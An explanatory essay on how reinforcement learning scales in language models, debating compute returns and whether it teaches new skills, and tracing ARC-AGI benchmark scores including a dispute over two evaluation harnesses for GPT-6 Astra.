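R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_mid is the compute that brings half of the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, which is close to a measured value, the model reaches 90 percent of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99 percent at ten times. The best recipe tested had a ceiling of about 61 percent on these problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one long run correctly predicted the result at 100,000 hours.

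The ceiling depended on the method. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent in one comparison, although it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the final recipe. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger model overtook the small one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some methods that looked better with little compute fell behind when given more. So adding compute to a fixed recipe eventually stops helping, and developers then have to improve the recipe or enlarge the model.

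These curves are less general than the scaling laws for pretraining. As Interconnects' *How to scale RL* explains, researchers use them to forecast the end of a training run from its beginning. Companies have reported steady gains without an obvious ceiling. Meta found that its Muse Spark model improved on its training tasks in proportion to the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, and improved smoothly on tasks it had not trained on. Microsoft AI (2026) describes similar gains over thousands of training steps. Both companies were describing their own products, and the middle of an S-shaped curve also looks like a logarithmic rise, so the gains could still level off.

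#### How it compares with pretraining

Ord estimates much lower returns. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more, whereas 100 times more reasoning compute achieves the same gain. Two earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times more reasoning compute helps about as much as 100 times more pretraining compute. From these figures, Ord concludes that it would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

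One reason is the scarce feedback that Sutskever described. Ord estimates that, per operation, a model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information from reinforcement learning as from pretraining.

The early gains still took little extra compute because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9 percent to the total. Once the two are equal, as xAI suggested they were for its Grok 4 model in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expected that after one or two more jumps, reinforcement learning would no longer bring progress for little added compute.

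Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts that lacked full labels. Khatri and colleagues' training recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older one, so OpenAI's 2024 methods may be a poor guide to later ones. The essay also estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. An OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath in April 2025, and a newer one needed 5 million that December. The newer model had a higher price per token, so the cost fell only threefold in those eight months.

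Ord's figure of a million is therefore very uncertain, and better methods could greatly reduce it. His budget argument is stronger because it holds for any slope. Once one part of a company's compute makes up most of the total, the company can't keep increasing that part tenfold every few months.

### New skills or better selection

Reinforcement learning could raise scores without teaching a model anything new. Suppose a model solves problem A 30 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves A 90 percent of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

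Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but their base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's answers to 25 problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of them, at least one answer contained valid reasoning.

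Some researchers have concluded that current reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions it could already produce, and that training on a stronger model's answers can add new ones. This would support critics who think present methods only rearrange what pretraining supplied.

Later experiments gave more varied results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) most often found the same trade-off, especially in mathematics. But training only on mathematics also improved results on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved. Success rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with a single attempt, and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024 attempts. The skill had carried over to a task the model had not practised. This transfer was unreliable, because when two different models were trained on the same mathematics problems, their performance changed in opposite directions on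 many other tasks.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in the answers. In 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers, the strategy appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the list left to search. But 16 answers are too few to prove that a strategy is new, because a strategy the base model uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44 percent of the time.

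Other researchers report larger effects from changing how models are trained. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, in which a small model found strategies beyond its original abilities after about 2,000 training steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can also take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

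For long tasks, the distinction between selecting and learning matters less than it seems. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 percent, it will succeed 36 percent of the time. None of the steps is new to the model, but it can now complete a task that it could not have completed before in any practical number of attempts. Epoch AI likewise says that reinforcement learning has made possible some tasks that no amount of reasoning compute could achieve before. Yue and colleagues' result is good evidence about the models they tested, but it does not show that selection can never amount to a new ability.

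### A new method or more compute

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much extra pretraining compute would have produced the same gains as reasoning training. It fits a curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's models, and estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a set of doctoral-level science questions. Estimates for other tests and models were mostly between 1 and 100 times, centred on about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they came from.

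The estimate of 10 includes the benefit of longer answers. For Anthropic's models, about half of the gain on a log scale came from the training and half from extended reasoning, which used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. About a tenth of the tests showed essentially no gain, and models improved little at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Fiction is hard to grade automatically, so developers have less to train on. Most tests have clear right answers, so the gain probably looks broader than it is.

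#### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two later OpenAI models show how much the method could save. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although earlier generations had each used about 100 times more than the one before. In the essay's rough illustration, if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in later training, the new techniques might match it with $20 million in pretraining and the same $2 million in later training.

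The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because companies would soon have scaled up the later training as far as they could without a bigger budget.

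Pretraining was still improving models despite GPT-4.5's lukewarm reception. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models to estimate how performance should improve with more pretraining. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, did at least roughly as well as that estimate predicted. But companies had found cheaper ways to improve models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

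#### Who can claim the result

Supporters and critics of scaling can both cite reasoning models as evidence for their view. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning on checkable tasks among the algorithmic changes that efficiency figures do not really capture. Amodei treats this training as one more objective that improves with compute.

The first reasoning models improved a lot with little additional training compute, so most of that improvement came from the method. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 model cost only about $1 million, compared with the tens of millions that leading companies often spend on pretraining. Companies then rapidly increased the compute used for this training. In *How far can reasoning models scale?*, Epoch AI described growth of about tenfold every few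 months and expected it to slow to about fourfold a year when it reached the limit of total training budgets.

This partly supports people who had said that bigger pretraining runs would not be enough. It supports LeCun's position less, because reasoning models are still language models with an extra stage of training.

### A test meant to defeat memorising

Each puzzle in the first version of ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. For example, the first grid might contain several shapes, and the second only the shape with a hole in it. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every square right. A 10 by 10 grid with ten possible colours has 10^100 possible answers, so a random guess has almost no chance of being correct.

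Memorising should not help much, because each puzzle has its own rule and the organisers do not publish the puzzles used for official scores. The rules rely on simple ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry. The second version has the same form but harder rules.

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. A player has to try actions, see what they do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols.

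| Version | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| 1: grid puzzles | 75.7% and 87.5% (December 2024) | 98%, at $0.52 a task (2026) |
| 2: harder grid puzzles | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| 3: games | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (September 2026) |

An early version of OpenAI's o3 got the two scores from December 2024. It got the higher one by using 172 times as much compute, which cost thousands of dollars per task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 98 percent at a tiny fraction of that cost.

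A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, not just on the share of games it solves, so a model that solves a game by trying everything gets little credit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

### Two ways of running the same test

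GPT-6 Astra has two official scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the program that passes a model each new screen of a test and carries out the moves it chooses. The dispute began in July 2026, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model at the time, had scored only 7.8 percent. It found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also deleted the oldest part of a game's record once the record grew past 175,000 characters.

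OpenAI ran the public games again with the model's reasoning preserved and with summaries in place of deletion. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. ARC Prize has since reported results from both kinds of harness:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | OpenAI's memory features | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
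| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies because every model gets the same minimal interface and has to decide for itself what to write in its notes. It also thinks a future general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. OpenAI argues that people use its models with memory features switched on.

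Both arguments are reasonable, but the two scores suit different purposes. The standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with other models. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent mixes the two harnesses. On the standard one, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent. The score with memory seems more relevant for judging whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game, because a person also remembers what they were thinking one move ago.

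Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that researchers warn Astra's scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization". The features that ARC Prize describes preserve the model's own earlier work without giving it instructions on how to play. But they also hide its reasoning from the testers, which makes the result harder to examine. In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported the same two figures.

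### What raised the scores

#### Compute

Reasoning compute clearly helped on the first version of ARC-AGI, where accuracy rose with the logarithm of compute. It explains much less of the later results. The price of a very high score on the first version fell to a tiny fraction of what o3's best run had cost, so models were getting better at using compute. On the games, Astra scored 96.7 percent with memory and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than with maximum effort on the standard harness. More reasoning sometimes made a run cheaper, probably because better plans needed fewer moves.

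Training compute may have contributed more, but companies publish too little about it for outsiders to tell. Pretraining alone had helped little. The organisers reported in late 2024 that the best scores on the first version of the test had risen only from zero with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o, despite a large increase in compute. Without the reinforcement learning that followed, the critics' prediction for this test would have looked correct.

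#### New training methods

The timing suggests that the new methods caused the gains. Scores on the first version jumped when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on a broad index of abilities also sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, around the time companies turned to reasoning models. The timing does not prove that the new methods were the cause, since companies were also improving their data.

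Astra's behaviour is more direct evidence. It kept notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate the maze-like game, then added others for combat and for the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize warns against comparing that trial with human results, because the people had no such tools. Even so, models now seem able to construct a new program when a game of this kind requires one. Chollet had argued that they could only reuse programs from their training.

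#### Practice for the test

Developers can also train a model on many puzzles of the same type. OpenAI trained o3 partly on the public practice puzzles for the first version, and any company can study the public games and write thousands like them. By Chollet's definition, such training should count against the score, but nobody outside the companies knows how much each model received.

The low scores at the start of each version fit this explanation. Models that had nearly mastered the grid puzzles scored close to zero on the games, although people find both manageable. But the organisers design each new version around things that current models do badly, which partly explains the low starting scores. The standard harness also lowered scores. Sol's score tripled with better memory settings, a change unrelated to practice.

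Success at games outside the test would be evidence that a model's skill doesn't come only from narrow practice. OpenAI says that Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after Sol's training data ends. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the game is a sequel and the training data could have included a lot about the original.

#### A test that measures too little

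ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has caught up with people on these games by ARC Prize's measure of efficiency. With OpenAI's memory features, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of the levels. Before the release, the organisers had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people.

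Astra was far less efficient by cost. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, while Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts. This gap matters to the argument about affordable intelligence, though prices for a given ability have been falling quickly.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calls the result "a meaningful step change". But the foundation writes that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and it had said when it released the games that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Unlike much of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they are short compared with the months an employee takes to learn a job. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test based on professional work, although OpenAI's definition of general intelligence refers to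 such work.

The result is still important despite these limits, because critics chose this kind of problem expecting scaled-up models to fail at it, and language models with additional training now succeed. If the early failures were strong evidence against present methods, the later successes must be at least some evidence for them. The scores do not show how much practice the models had. ARC Prize is considering new tests of self-improvement and open-ended invention. A high score from existing models on the day such a test appeared, before anyone could train for it, would be much better evidence of general skill than a high score a year later.
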